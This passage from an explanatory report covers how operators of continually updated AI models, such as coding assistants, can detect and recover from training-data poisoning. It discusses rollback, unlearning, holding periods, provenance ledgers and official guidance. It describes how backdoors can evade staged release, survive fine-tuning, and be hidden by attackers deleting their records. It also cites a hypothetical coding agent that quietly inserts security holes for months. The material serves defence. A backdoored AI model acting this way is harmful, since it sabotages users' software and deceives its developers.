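Tests on trusted data are therefore most useful if the operator writes them for likely targets, though this still requires guessing what an attacker wants. For a coding assistant, these targets might include security settings, little-used libraries and the names of large customers.

After testing, the operator can release the checkpoint to a small share of users first. This limits the number of people a bad update harms and reveals broad problems quickly, but it does much less against a backdoor. If 1% of users have a combined 100,000 conversations a day and a trigger appears in one conversation in a million, it will appear about once every ten days, and somebody then has to notice the result. An attacker who controls the trigger can wait for the full release before using it.

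### Rolling back to a clean date

AWS recommends keeping versions of both the training data and the model so that the operator can return to a known good version. Restoring an old checkpoint is fairly quick. OpenAI took about a day to restore the previous GPT-4o after the sycophantic update, and it was obvious which version to restore because the problem began with a particular release.

After a poisoning attack, the operator needs to know when the first injected record entered training, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem. If the system saves a checkpoint every five hours, a month of undetected poisoning affects about 144 checkpoints. An operator that deletes checkpoints after two weeks would then have no clean one left.

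If the operator knows what the bad behaviour looks like, it can search the checkpoints for when the behaviour first appeared. It tests the middle checkpoint, discards the half that can't contain the change, and repeats, which takes about eight tests for 144 checkpoints. The poisoning may have started earlier, though. As described earlier, an attacker can prepare a model over many updates before any damage is visible, and clean preference tuning can deactivate a backdoor without removing it. If provenance records show the date of the earliest suspect record, it is safer to restore a checkpoint from before then.

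The operator must also be careful about training on honest customers' sessions with the bad checkpoint. As with the malicious library, these sessions can bring the behaviour back even after the operator has deleted the attacker's records.

Rollback also doesn't undo anything the model has already done. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding agent that has been adding security holes to American software for nine months before its developer finds out. Replacing the model is easier than fixing the software, because every system updated in those nine months is suspect and its owners can no longer tell safe code from poisoned code.

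### Removing the influence of chosen records

Rolling back also discards everything the model learned from legitimate records after the clean date. Machine unlearning instead removes the influence of chosen records from a trained model. NIST distinguishes exact methods, which retrain the model from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint without those records, from approximate methods, which adjust the existing parameters. Exact methods give stronger guarantees but need more computation.

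The click-rate model from earlier shows the difference. Twenty fake clicks among 1,020 views had raised its prediction from 5% to 6.9%. Exact unlearning retrains on the 1,000 honest views and returns to 5%. One approximate method takes a single step:

θ_new = θ − H⁻¹ · (mean gradient on the remaining records)

Here θ is the poisoned parameter and H is the curvature at that point. The gradient is 0.0186 and the curvature is 0.0639, so θ falls by 0.29, from −2.61 to −2.90. The prediction becomes 5.2%, so the update removes nearly 90% of the error without retraining. A language model has billions of parameters, so an operator can only estimate H, and the model's loss is far less regular than the loss in this example.

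Neither method works without a list of the bad records. If the operator finds only ten of the fake clicks, even exact unlearning leaves a prediction of 5.9%. An incomplete list may be enough to remove a simple backdoor. In the pretraining experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents created a backdoor but 100 didn't, so an operator who found 150 of the 250 and retrained without them might remove the backdoor.

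NIST mentions a technique called poison forensics that could help compile the list. It traces an attack detected in the deployed model back to the training records that caused it. This requires a copy of the training data, which is another reason to keep snapshots.

Training many models on separate groups of accounts, as in the voting method from the previous section, reduces the computation needed for exact removal. With 100 groups, deleting one account means retraining only one model. This reduction mostly disappears against an attacker with many accounts, because 200 accounts assigned at random would affect about 87 of the 100 groups.

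Operators can also remove the bad behaviour without identifying the records that caused it, by pruning the model (deleting some of its parameters) or fine-tuning it on clean examples. But NIST reports that backdoors can survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training, and corrective examples only weakened the German backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo.

NIST discusses unlearning as a way to protect privacy, not as a remedy for poisoning. Unlearning for privacy aims to remove the influence of a person's data, but after an attack the aim is to remove a behaviour, which needs a different test. An operator that has unlearned the suspect records should therefore also test for the behaviour.

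### The cost of waiting

A holding period conflicts with rapid reinforcement learning, which works best on data from the model being trained. If Cursor held records for 14 days while producing a checkpoint every five hours, each record would come from a model 67 updates behind the current one.

A training program can partly correct for this by multiplying each reward by

w = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

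the probability that the current model would take action a in situation s, divided by the probability that the old model took it. The trouble is that an answer consists of many tokens, and their ratios multiply. If each of 200 tokens has become 2% more likely, the answer's weight is about 52. If each has become 2% less likely, it is about 0.02. A few records then dominate the update while most hardly count, which also gives an attacker a chance to have one of the dominant records.

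Longer tasks may ease the conflict a little. Jackson and colleagues say that Composer now receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but they expect future agents to work in the background for hours before a user returns. They are adapting their training to this less frequent but clearer feedback. Waiting a few hours for checks would then matter less, though waiting two weeks would still be a problem.

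An operator could also run two training loops. The fast loop would train only a small adapter on recent records, and the slow loop would update the main model on records that had passed the holding period and a review. Discarding the adapter every month would limit how long a poisoned adapter update could last, but it wouldn't protect anyone before then. Useful changes would also be lost unless the slow loop reproduced them in the main model.

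### Keeping provenance while deleting personal data

Companies can trace a checkpoint to its records only while those records exist, but privacy rules often require deletion. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for example, gives people a right to have personal data erased, with exceptions, and forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than its purpose requires. The NSA recommends an append-only database "where feasible" but acknowledges part of this conflict by accepting that operators may have to delete older material that is no longer relevant.

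A partial solution is to keep the text out of the permanent ledger. For each record, the ledger would hold a random identifier, the arrival time, a hash of the contents and a list of the snapshots that included the record. The operator would store the text elsewhere, encrypted with a separate key for each account, and would delete someone's data by destroying their key. The hash should also depend on a secret. Otherwise, anyone could guess a short message and check the guess by hashing it. Even then, the remaining entries might count as personal data if the operator could link them to a person.

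After such a deletion, an investigator could still see that a record existed and which checkpoints used it, but not its contents. The operator also couldn't repeat the original training run exactly. An attacker could exploit this by requesting deletion of their records once the poisoned checkpoint was deployed. Retraining without the deleted records would meet both the privacy request and the operator's security needs, but the operator would have to pay for retraining each time.

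Differential privacy helps with both problems in principle. It adds noise to training so that including one record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε measures how loose the guarantee is. Because this limits each record's influence, researchers have also proposed it as a defence against poisoning. But for k records, the limit rises to e^(kε). With ε = 0.1, one record can change a probability by up to about 11%, but 100 records can change it by up to a factor of about 22,000, so the guarantee gives no protection against the attacks described earlier. Smaller values of ε require more noise, and NIST warns that differentially private models may be less accurate.

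### What official guidance recommends

The main guidance documents largely agree but differ in emphasis. Many companies follow the lists from OWASP, a non-profit foundation.

| Source | Keeping data and models apart | Keeping track of versions | Responding to a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Access controls on training data | Proof of provenance and integrity | Trace the poison; prune, retrain or fine-tune the model |
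| NSA and partner agencies | Secure pipelines and isolated processing | Hashes, signatures and an append-only ledger | Abort training and audit the database |
| OWASP | Separate environments and sandboxing | Data version control and bills of materials | Deployment tools that support rollback |

The NSA gives the most specific guidance on user feedback. It says operators must verify and validate a model again each time they introduce new data or user feedback, and must protect that data to the same standard as other training data. A model that changes every five hours would therefore need several full rounds of validation a day.

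Two other pieces of its advice fit poorly with the experiments described earlier. It says slow changes are more likely to be natural drift and abrupt ones an attack. But Rubinstein and colleagues poisoned a network detector by raising traffic only 5% a week, and a legitimate change in a library's hours is abrupt. It also recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples if there are few of them, but more clean data didn't stop the simple backdoor in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

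NIST usefully observes that the attacks on Tay, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal relied on the systems continuing to update after release. However, it treats all three as documented poisoning and says Tay was updated in real time, which Microsoft's public statements don't establish.

None of this guidance measures how well its recommendations work together, though NIST summarises research on individual defences and their limits. The NSA calls filtering a best-effort task and says that model providers should ideally publish evidence, such as test results, that their filters work. The NSA doesn't provide such evidence for its own recommended measures, and neither do OWASP or AWS. Operators therefore can't learn from this guidance how long a holding period should be, or how many attacks they would prevent by using separate credentials.

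In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its top 10 security risks for LLM applications, based on research that OWASP (2026) describes as grounded in thousands of real AI security incidents. Data and model poisoning is fifth, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, after prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency and supply-chain risks. It was fourth in 2025. Excessive agency, now third, means giving an AI system more freedom or access than it needs, which would also let a log-reading agent reach a model's files.
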